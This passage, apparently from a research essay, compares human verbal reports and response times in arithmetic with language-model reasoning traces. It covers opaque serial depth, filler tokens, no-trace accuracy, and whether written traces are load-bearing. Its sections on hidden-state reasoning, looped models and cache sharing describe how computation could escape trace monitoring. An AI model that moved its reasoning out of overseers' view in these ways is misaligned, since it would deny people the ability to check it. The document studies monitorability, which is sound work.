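Counting took 0.54 seconds longer with the demanding task than with the easy one, while retrieval took only 0.27 seconds longer. As percentages, the increases were about 22% for both counting and decomposition, and about 26% for retrieval. Hubber and colleagues analysed the raw times and concluded that working memory mattered most for counting. Cragg and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the times, which amounts to comparing proportions, and concluded that working memory mattered to a similar extent for all three strategies.

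Cragg and colleagues see no clear explanation for the conflict with earlier studies. The choice of scale may explain part of it, but probably not all, because in Hubber and colleagues' first experiment counting and decomposition took about equally long under the easier conditions, but the demanding task slowed counting more.

So retrieval does need working memory, or at least attention, but this doesn't mean that it produces intermediate steps a person could report. Even in Ericsson and Simon's account of 3 + 4, the question and the answer take up working memory, and a second task could interfere with them.

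People told to retrieve answers may also sometimes have calculated them quickly instead. Half of the sums paired a one-digit number with a two-digit one, as in 27 + 8, and few people are likely to have memorised those. After each block of problems, people rated how often they had used the required strategy, but this check is itself a verbal report.

### Whether reports match response times

Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, found that the strategies adults reported for simple arithmetic shifted with the instructions they received. If people report more counting after hearing that counting is normal, they may only be telling the experimenter what the experimenter seems to expect.

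But the instructions may also have changed how people solved the problems. Adults in Cragg and colleagues' study took about 2.3 seconds when told to count and 0.8 seconds when told to retrieve the answer, so people can evidently change strategy on request. Reports that shift with the instructions may therefore be true each time, but they would then be a poor guide to what people do without such instructions. Robinson's results, from the same year as Kirk and Ashcraft's, were more favourable to verbal reports, though they concerned children doing subtraction.

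Response times can help show whether a report is true. Ericsson describes a 1978 study by Hamilton and Sanford in which people saw two letters, such as MO or RP, and judged whether they were in alphabetical order. People took longer when the letters were close together in the alphabet. From the times alone, one might suppose that people used a single process that took longer for neighbouring letters.

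People's reports suggested otherwise. They said they had known the order directly on some trials and had recited part of the alphabet on others, such as L, M, N, O before accepting MO, or R, S, T, U, V before rejecting RP. When people reported reciting, their times rose steadily with the number of letters, at about the normal speed of reciting the alphabet. When they reported knowing the order directly, the distance between the letters made no difference to their times.

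Hamilton and Sanford concluded that the original effect came from mixing two processes, because people had to recite more often when the letters were close. Rickard also succeeded in separating trials by reported strategy. In both cases the reports predicted a pattern in response times that participants are unlikely to have known about, which supports the reports much more strongly than their plausibility does.

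### Counting too fast to notice

Single-digit addition is a harder case, because adults might be counting without knowing it. Groen and Parkman found that the smaller digit best predicted how long first graders took to add two digits, as one would expect if the children counted up from the larger one. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* (Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues, 2017) reports that each extra unit in the smaller digit added about 410 milliseconds for children but only about 20 for adults. Groen and Parkman thought 20 milliseconds too fast for counting and proposed that adults retrieve the answers from memory.

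But then it is unclear why the smaller number affects adults' response times. One possibility is that adults usually retrieve the answer but occasionally count. Silent counting takes adults around 125 milliseconds per step, so counting on 16% of problems would produce an average slope of 20 milliseconds (0.16 × 125). Another is that larger sums are harder to retrieve because more problems share the same answer and interfere with one another.

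The third possibility is that adults never stopped counting but became very fast at it. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, call this automatized counting. In this account, years of practice turn silent counting into a rapid scan along the number sequence that takes tens of milliseconds per item. The scan should work only when both numbers are 4 or less, because people can't keep more than about four items in a single focus of attention.

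Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues scanned the brains of 128 people, from eight-year-olds to adults, while they solved addition problems with sums of up to 10. In the eight- and nine-year-olds, many of whom still count, activity in three brain regions rose with the size of the sum. If older people retrieve the answers, there is no particular reason for activity in those regions to keep rising with the sum. If they still count, but faster, it should keep rising, but only when both numbers are small.

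The second prediction largely held. In participants older than ten, activity in all three regions still rose with the sum when both numbers were 4 or less, but not reliably when one of them was 5 or more. In the left intraparietal sulcus, a region central to number processing, the effect for small numbers grew stronger with age. Researchers could not have found this difference between small and large numbers from response times alone, because the times rose at similar rates. When adults answered aloud, each extra unit in the sum added 59 milliseconds for the smaller numbers and 67 for the larger ones.

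The evidence for automatized counting is still indirect. When the researchers compared small and larger numbers directly in adults, the difference was reliable in only one of the three regions. A region involved in so much numerical work could respond to the size of a sum for reasons other than counting.

Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues looked for the steps of a calculation in people's movements. Thirty adults solved additions and subtractions by sliding a finger across a tablet to the answer on a number line from 0 to 10. The finger first headed towards the larger number in the problem and then turned towards the answer. The path for 9 − 8 at first matched the path for 9 − 0, then the path for 9 − 1, then 9 − 2, and so on. The paths separated about 60 milliseconds later for each extra unit subtracted from 9.

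This looks like someone moving along a mental number line one step at a time. However, answering by pointing at a number line may make people more likely to think this way, so the result may not apply to people who just say the answer.

If automatized counting is real, an adult who says "I just knew that 3 + 2 is 5" computed the answer rather than remembering it, but had no steps to notice. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this, since a compiled procedure leaves no more in working memory than retrieval does. So when people can't report any steps, we can't tell from that whether they retrieved the answer or computed it.

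In alphabet arithmetic, by contrast, Rickard's participants became as fast on +7 problems as on +3 problems, which shows that they had stopped counting. Practice can apparently either replace a procedure with memory or make the procedure too fast to notice, and people may describe both in the same words.

### Four predictions for language models

These findings suggest four predictions about reasoning traces. All are inferences from people to models, and the psychologists who ran the experiments did not make them.

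1. A model's need for a trace should depend on the particular problem as well as the type of problem. A model that can multiply two familiar numbers without writing may need a trace for two unfamiliar numbers of the same length, just as Rickard's students remembered only the problems they had practised.

2. Further training on one type of problem should reduce the need for a trace, even if the model goes on writing one. Testing the model on new problems, as Logan tested people on new letters, would help to show whether it has stored the answers or learned to carry out the procedure inside its layers, as people may do in automatized counting.

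3. A model that retrieves an answer but has to explain it will tend to describe a standard procedure that it didn't use. If it writes this explanation before the answer, changing one of the steps should seldom change the answer.

4. When retrieval fails, a model that is free to write should go back to a procedure. Its written steps should then be load-bearing, meaning that the answer causally depends on them. Two traces from the same model could therefore look alike, although only one of them did any work.

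Several differences between people and models limit the comparison. People who think aloud are reporting on a process that would have happened anyway, and they get the same answers when they work in silence. A model may need its trace to reach the answer, so in this respect a trace is more like working on paper than like speech.

People and models should also respond differently to difficulty. Ericsson and Simon note that people tend to fall silent or leave things out when a task puts a heavy load on working memory, so their reports are least complete when the thinking is hardest. A model that uses its trace to store intermediate results should write more as the task gets harder.

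Detailed steps are also weaker evidence from a model than from a person. A person who mentions a specific subgoal without being asked would have had trouble inventing it on the spot. A language model has learned from a vast number of worked solutions and can easily write correct partial products for an answer it already has.

People also have to notice that retrieval has failed before they return to a procedure. They have some sense of when to trust their memory. A model without a similar sense may give a wrong answer from memory when it could have worked out the right one, and may then write a trace to support the wrong answer.

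## How much a model can work out without writing

A language model that has to answer immediately has only one forward pass to find the answer. A person counting silently through the alphabet can continue until they lose track, because each count starts from the last. If a problem takes more steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write some of them down, recall the answer or guess.

### Many operations at once, few in a row

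Adding up 16 numbers takes 15 additions. One person has to do them one after another, but eight people can each add a pair at the same time, then four of them can add those results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in four rounds. A transformer works like the group, with each layer performing a huge number of small operations in parallel.

Some problems can't be divided among a group of people. Suppose the rule is to halve a number if it is even, and otherwise to triple it and add one. Starting from 7, ten rounds give 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20 and 10. Extra people are little help, because each round needs the result of the one before. In a transformer, each round would use up some of the layers, and the forward pass ends after the last layer.

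Writing lets a model work through a longer chain of steps. Once the model has written "22", the next pass receives that number at the first layer and can use every layer for the next round. A model that writes out all ten numbers gets at least ten sequential passes.

Theorists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple operations called gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises earlier proofs, including one by Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, that a shallow circuit can do anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do in one pass. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant or grows only logarithmically as the input gets longer. Without writing, the transformer therefore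 can't solve a problem that needs a deeper circuit once the input is long enough.

Two other papers proved what writing adds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed in essence that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and *T* written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that writing adds little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They also showed that if the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm.

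These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They don't give the number of steps a particular model can take before it has to write.

### Opaque serial depth

To get a figure for real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable text. They measure this length in elementary operations, called gates, rather than layers, because people disagree about what counts as a layer. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. Each gate on the longest path adds 1 to the depth, so adding *n* numbers in pairs takes a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up.

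Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest one:

Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

The circuits must be of reasonable size, meaning the number of gates can't grow faster than some fixed power of the number of weights. A language model's opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between one point where it passes through something people can read, usually a token, and the next such point.

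Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden neurons then replace any negative total with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron has a single input, so it needs one multiplication and one check for a negative number. The depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
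- In the second hidden layer, the four multiplications happen side by side, adding the four products takes two rounds, and the check takes one more. The depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, the two sums would each take three rounds instead of two, and the total would be 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons to the original network would bring the total to 13. Extra layers add more depth than extra width does.

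The same method gives these upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The length of the text barely affects the bound. For the largest model, cutting the text from 131,072 tokens to 1,024 lowers the bound only from 11,662 to 11,522.

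Each unit of depth is a single operation such as an addition, and one step of reasoning, such as going from 7 to 22, might take the model hundreds of them. A depth of 11,662 therefore doesn't necessarily allow 11,662 steps of reasoning. The figure is also an upper bound, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and nobody can search through all the possible circuits to find out. Even if no shallower circuit exists, training may not have taught the model to use the full depth.

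For these reasons, we can't use the bounds to identify which tasks need text. We would have to know that every possible way of doing a task exceeds the model's depth limit, and for most tasks nobody knows this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention one kind of planning, in which actions have uncertain results. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no low-depth circuit can solve it in general. But this applies to planning problems of unlimited size, and a model might still solve a small one in a single pass.

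### A table in place of depth

The definition limits the size of circuits because a large enough table can replace any computation. A circuit that lists the right output for every possible input can be shallow, however many steps it took to work out the entries. For the halving and tripling rule, a table could store the result after ten rounds for every starting number below 1,000, such as 10 for a start of 7. Finding an answer would then take one lookup instead of ten rounds.

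A lookup table is the formal counterpart of retrieval. Rickard's students did something similar when they stopped working out 4 # 17 and remembered the answer, 31, though this comparison is an inference. In both cases, the drawback is that each stored answer covers only one question. A table for starting numbers of up to three digits needs about a thousand entries, but one for numbers of up to 20 digits needs 10²⁰, far more than any model's weights could hold.

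Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is unreasonable to deny that a system is reasoning just because all its answers could have been stored in advance. Their size limit excludes tables that cover every input, but a model can still have a partial table of problems that came up often in its training and work out the rest. Opaque serial depth describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, so it can't show which problems are in the table. Forecasting whether a model needs its written reasoning for a given problem requires knowing how familiar the problem is as well as how many steps it takes.

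### Reasoning in hidden states

All these figures hold only if people can read the trace. If they can't, the hidden computation gets deeper with every token. The figures therefore depend on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. They suggest testing whether someone can use the text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering whether training pushed the model to imitate human writing.

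*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) proposes a more specific but fairly permissive rule for deciding which tokens count as readable, which a developer can apply before training a model. The model must first have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material that people understand, such as prose or code. The developer must not have added new tokens without a human meaning or turned existing ones into a code for something else. Training also must not adjust the tokens as continuous quantities, as it does with the values inside the layers.

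For a standard transformer, the resulting measure, NLS depth, is roughly

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and *S* is the length of the text. A model with 60 layers, a *d* of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling *d* would add only 240, while doubling the number of layers would add another 4,920. Among openly available models that write traces, none has an NLS depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over the years. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Gemma, because Sheffield and colleagues allow different gates.

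A developer can determine a model's NLS depth in advance only because it doesn't depend on most of what happens later. If further training makes the model's written reasoning unintelligible, its NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

The measure is mainly meant to catch designs that reason in hidden states, the long lists of numbers that layers pass to one another. Meta's COCONUT, for example, feeds the hidden state from the last layer straight back into the first, without choosing a token. After 1,000 such steps, the 60-layer model above would have a depth of 4.9 million. Other designs differ in what they carry over from one step to the next:

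| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | One forward pass |
| Looped transformer, which runs its layers *k* times per token | Hidden states during the pass, then written tokens | *k* times as much |
| COCONUT | Hidden states | One pass times the number of steps |
| Abstract CoT | New tokens with no human meaning | One pass times the number of steps |
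| Model with an unreadable memory | Hidden states saved between uses | No fixed limit |

In an ordinary transformer, a long enough chain of steps has to go through text. A model like COCONUT could do the same chain in hidden states, so it would write out reasoning only because it tends to, not because it needs to. For such a model, a task's difficulty would be no reason to expect the answer to depend on the written reasoning.

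### How deep is Astra?

This became a practical question in early September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) described the worry that part of the model's reasoning would no longer appear in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, 2026). Pachocki blamed confused reporting and wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

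If this is right and refers to all of a model's hidden computation, Astra is nothing like a scaled-up COCONUT. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, also points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation, just as adding ordinary layers does. A larger model could likewise need to write less reasoning than a small one.

A twofold difference in depth could still matter. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Even a doubling would equal years of growth in depth among open models.

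Pachocki also didn't specify whether the depth is for one token or a whole trace. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, explains why this matters. A transformer caches its intermediate results for each token so that later passes can read them. Normally, each layer can read only results from lower layers, so nothing gets from the top back to the bottom. But some looped designs save memory by reusing slots in the cache. With ten loops and five slots, the results of the sixth loop replace those of the first. When the model processes the next token, its first loop can read what the sixth loop produced for the previous token and continue from there. The hidden computation would then get longer with every token, even if the tokens were meaningless. Nothing public establishes that Astra works this way.

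### What models solve without a trace

Depth limits what a model could do in one pass. To measure what models actually do, researchers make them answer immediately and count the correct answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, did this with 907 fairly easy problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right without written reasoning and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of it. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 20.2% right and Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, got 9.7%.

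Greenblatt had to assemble a new set of problems because models had apparently memorised the better-known sets. On several of those sets, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of the answers right without writing out its reasoning, and it did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. On the new set, its accuracy fell as the problems got harder. Logan had used a similar test on people. When the size of the digit no longer affected their response times, Logan concluded that they had stopped counting. If difficulty doesn't affect a model's accuracy when it can't write out its reasoning, the model is probably retrieving the answers.

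Another way to report such results is by time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the UK AI Security Institute's measurements on mathematics problems. Without a reasoning trace, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) arrives at a similar range, 15 to 40 minutes, from a wider set of tasks, but the estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to find where it starts to fail. A curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks gives 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail all of them, lowers this to about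 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy gives about 9 minutes.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Astra got every answer right in simple arithmetic and in a lookup task with chains of up to ten links, but solved only 31% of the sudoku problems and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which combine sudoku with arithmetic. A half-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether Astra can do a particular half-hour task without writing.

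Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), asked questions that chain several facts together. One asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom a city's airport is named. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city less and less directly:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
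|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as expected if the model has to work through the links. Subramani made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Subramani estimates from 24 such prompts that Astra can manage four or five links when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can manage two or three. The samples are small, with 20 to 50 answers per question. A person who knew all the facts could probably answer even the longest version in under two minutes, which is far shorter than Astra's measured horizon.

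Subramani suspects that looping helps a model with these questions. If an early layer stores the fact about the airport but the model identifies the city only in a later layer, an ordinary transformer can't retrieve the fact unless a still later layer also stores it. A looped transformer runs the early layers again, so it has another chance to retrieve the fact. On this account, a model's computation can consist of a series of retrievals, as Rickard argued for mental arithmetic.

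MBaert tested longer chains of randomly generated arithmetic, in which each line changes one of four variables. Without written reasoning, Astra could follow chains about four times as long as Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, before its accuracy fell to half. MBaert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the final result of a long, simple chain without doing every step. New versions of the test used operations that block the most obvious shortcuts. Every model scored lower on them, but Astra still did about three times as well as the others.

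These gains are hard to explain by a factor of two in depth alone. MBaert concludes that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing. This is compatible with Pachocki's statement, because depth only limits how much of this reasoning is possible, and GPT-4 may have used a small part of its depth.

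### Removing the steps

The closest thing to practice for a model is training that gradually removes its written steps. The multiplication model described earlier learned to multiply without them in this way.

Sheffield and colleagues note that this kind of training does not change a model's opaque depth, because the model still has the same layers and tokens. The training only makes better use of the layers. The number of steps a model can learn to do without writing should therefore be limited. Beyond that limit, the model would have to write the remaining steps down or memorise the answers.

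The parallel with people is weak in several ways. Logan's and Rickard's subjects mostly stopped calculating and remembered the answers, whereas the multiplication model kept calculating without writing out the steps. It is more like the adults who, according to the theory of automatized counting, still count but no longer notice. People can also return to the old procedure, as Logan's subjects did when they met new letters and went straight back to counting. A model that has to answer immediately can't do this. Researchers also can't look for a gradual speed-up in a model, because a forward pass takes about as long whether the model has seen a problem once or a thousand times.

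### Filling the space

Filler tokens are irrelevant text, such as "1 2 3" or lorem ipsum, placed between the question and the answer. Adding them is more like giving someone a moment to think than giving them practice, because the model learns nothing from them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler could help as much as written reasoning on certain tasks, but cited earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on ordinary questions and mathematics.

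Newer models often do better with filler. In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Lorem ipsum, rows of dots, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. The gains were larger on generated arithmetic, where counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. But the same filler lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

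Filler probably works by letting the model do more computation at each layer. Every filler token goes through all the layers, and the final token can draw on the results. In the example of adding 16 numbers, this is like adding people but not rounds. The repeated "Let me think." that Gekhman and colleagues used probably helped with factual questions for a similar reason.

In a ten-second silent pause, a person can count forward ten or more letters, with each step building on the last. Ten filler tokens give an ordinary transformer ten more positions where it can compute in parallel, but its longest chain of steps stays almost the same length. A looped model with the kind of shared cache that MBaert describes would be more like the person, because its hidden chain of steps could continue from one filler token to the next.

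A trace gives a model extra tokens as well as useful content, so comparing it with no trace overstates how necessary the content is. For Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, a full trace adds 45 points over no trace and about 39 over filler. Astra gained even more from filler on what appears to be almost the same set of problems, rising from 77% correct with no trace or filler to about 90% after 500 filler numbers, roughly Opus 4.5's score with a full trace.

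## Response times and reasoning length: do the same problems slow people and models?

A forward pass takes about as long for a hard question as for an easy one, so researchers can't time a model the way Logan timed people counting through the alphabet. But they can count the tokens in a reasoning model's trace, which varies in length. If models write more on the problems that take people longer, people's response times might help predict where written reasoning matters.

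### Seconds and tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared people's response times with the length of models' reasoning on the same seven kinds of problem: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning about short everyday scenes, and ARC puzzles. Solving an ARC puzzle means working out how some coloured grids changed into others and applying the same change to a new grid. Hu and Wang reused six of the seven tasks in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026). They list 60 people for 168 sums, 24 for 32 syllogisms and 310 for 84 relational problems.

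For DeepSeek-R1, the main model, the correlation between people's response times and the length of the model's reasoning traces averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind, according to Hu and Wang. Trace length therefore accounts for roughly a third of the variation in response times on such problems. Davidson (2026) reports in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* that the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 between tasks. When de Varda and colleagues compared the averages for whole tasks, it rose to 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, people took the least time and models wrote the shortest traces on arithmetic problems, while ARC problems took people the longest and drew the longest traces from models.

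The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven averages, and almost any measure of difficulty would rate a short sum as easier than an ARC puzzle. The match is much looser among the ARC puzzles. Wang (2026) reanalysed the published data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models.

Three letters to the journal challenged the comparison. As Hu and Wang recount, Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike but work differently. Hu argued that the tokens may help a model produce later tokens without recording the computation behind the answer. Vankov and colleagues noted that models write long traces even for 2 + 2, and suspected that training had taught them how much to write rather than how to match effort to the problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had found a regularity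 worth explaining and weren't claiming a shared mechanism.

### Effort settings and carried digits

To test whether the match with people depends on how much a model writes, Hu and Wang ran OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on the six tasks at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The match hardly changed, with correlations across task averages of 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892.

However, the effort setting also hardly changed the traces, which on arithmetic were about as long at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang write that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length, and by that standard their result is weak. They conclude that the setting only sets a maximum length, and that training determines how much a model writes on each problem. If so, a model may write a long trace because similar problems needed one in training, whether or not it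 needs one now.

Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without a carry with sums that need one, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones, each in digits and in words. People took longer on the harder version in all eight comparisons, and the difference was reliable in six. Repeating the eight comparisons for two models at three effort levels gives 48, and the traces were longer on the harder version in 47 of them. Because the effort setting made so little difference, these are closer to 16 separate results than to 48, but the pattern is still consistent.

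The sum 47 + 38 takes no longer to read than 47 + 32, but it needs an extra step, carrying. People were reliably slower when they had to carry in sums written in digits, but not in sums written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern at every effort level, while the smaller model didn't. Hu and Wang argue that general wordiness is unlikely to produce such a specific match. But they infer the pattern from finding a reliable effect of carrying for digits and not for words. Comparing the two effects directly would be stronger evidence.

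This is the closest that trace length comes to the human problem-size effect, in which people take longer over larger sums, but it doesn't show that the model had to write down the carry. Some models can multiply four-digit numbers without writing anything, so GPT-OSS-120B can probably add 47 and 38 in a single forward pass. If so, the length of its trace would closely follow human effort even though the model didn't need the trace to get the answer. This is an inference, because Hu and Wang didn't test the models without traces.

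### Explanations, judgements and invented words

Addition has a standard procedure, and a model could have learned from its training text that carrying takes more words. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, chose a task whose form gives less away. Abductive reasoning means picking the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one question, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. Did Alec jump up in front of everyone, or did Alec's phone ring during a performance? (It was the phone.)

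Arthur gave 160 such questions to 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Long questions take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of question length before comparing response times with trace lengths. All seven reasoning models still wrote more on questions that took people longer. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. That difference was too small to be reliable, so some of the correlation may have little to do with training a model to reason.

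Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked how likely one everyday event was to follow from another, such as worse traffic after a highway accident. The length of a model's reasoning trace was a better predictor of how much people disagreed than of how long they took to answer. The highest correlation with disagreement was 0.50, for Gemini 3, and the highest with response time was half that.

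For invented words, people's response times and the length of models' reasoning traces showed almost no match. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked Italian speakers questions such as whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). Two experiments, two reasoning models and two prompts gave eight correlations between response time and trace length. Only one was statistically significant, and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. Each correlation used just 50 items. The models also agreed with people's choices little more often than chance, so they may have been making a different kind of judgement.

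Davidson tested judgements that have no right answer. Six models and 1,854 people judged the same pairs of made-up social media posts, choosing which post was more likely to break a policy on hate speech. Davidson set the difficulty in advance. The choice is easy when one post contains a far more offensive term than the other, but harder when both contain the same slur, because one then has to weigh things like the topic and the replies. People took 31% longer over same-slur pairs than over other pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

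| Task | Correlation of response time with trace length |
|---|---|
| Abductive reasoning (Arthur) | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Likelihood of everyday events (Kamath and colleagues) | 0.25 at most |
| Invented words (Chen and colleagues) | −0.10 to 0.28 |
| Offensive posts, single decisions (Davidson) | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Offensive posts, averaged by the terms they contain (Davidson) | 0.85 to 0.93 |

The last two rows come from the same decisions. A single response time depends heavily on how fast the person reads and whether they are paying attention, and averaging over many decisions removes much of this noise. But averaging alone doesn't raise the correlations. They stayed at 0.14 to 0.19 when Davidson grouped the pairs at random, and rose only when the pairs in a group shared a source of difficulty. Response times therefore seem to predict trace length much better for kinds of problem than for single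 problems.

Noise is unlikely to explain all the low figures. Kamath and colleagues averaged over 25 to 30 people for each question, and Chen and colleagues over about 60. Averaging over runs also raised the correlations for Arthur's models. For GPT-OSS-20B, averaging 25 runs at the randomness setting its developer recommends raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

### Why length is not load

Even a perfect correlation between human response times and trace length would show only that models write longer traces for the problems that take people longer. It would not show the load on a trace, meaning the share of the model's computation that passes through it, because a model can write a long trace without using it.

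DeepSeek-R1 did something similar with easy sentences. People have more trouble with "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion" than with "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed", because at first they take the memo to be what the secretary typed. Across 114 such pairs, DeepSeek-R1 typically wrote 200 to 300 more tokens about the confusing version. The gap was larger for sentences such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. On average, the model wrote over 1,000 more tokens about these than about matching sentences that ended sensibly, as in "than boys did".

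So far the model resembles a human reader, but its traces for the sensible sentences often ran to about 1,000 tokens, with a second cluster at about 3,000. On some easy sentences the model reached an answer and then kept writing. Trace length ranks the sentences correctly by difficulty, but using it to measure load would overstate the work needed for easy questions, such as who graduated.

Longer reasoning often makes little difference to a model's answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for a marginal gain in performance. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) finds that beyond a certain length, further writing brings no matching improvement. Kamath and colleagues compared low with high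 reasoning effort on 30 of their likelihood questions and never found a reliable change in a model's typical answer.

If length measured work, a reasoning trace for two unrelated problems posed together should be about as long as the two separate traces combined. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of this on 250 pairs of mathematics problems. All ten models failed the test, although most wrote longer traces for harder single problems.

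Length also depends on when a person or model gives up. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Some people who failed had made only a few changes to the grid, which suggests that they soon stopped trying. The models kept going, and their failed traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang was comparing different models on the same puzzle, not one model's successful and failed attempts. In relational reasoning, by contrast, the models' successful traces were longer than their failed ones when Wang analysed the models separately from people.

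A long trace can therefore come from a problem with many steps, a model that has stopped making progress, or a tendency to write at length. Wang suggests giving models random limits on how much they can write and measuring how often they succeed at each limit. This would come closer to measuring load because it would show how much extra writing improves the answers.

### When the model has seen the problem before

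Response times also depend on what people have practised, as Rickard found with 4 # 17. A problem that is new to the people in an experiment may have appeared many times in a model's training data.

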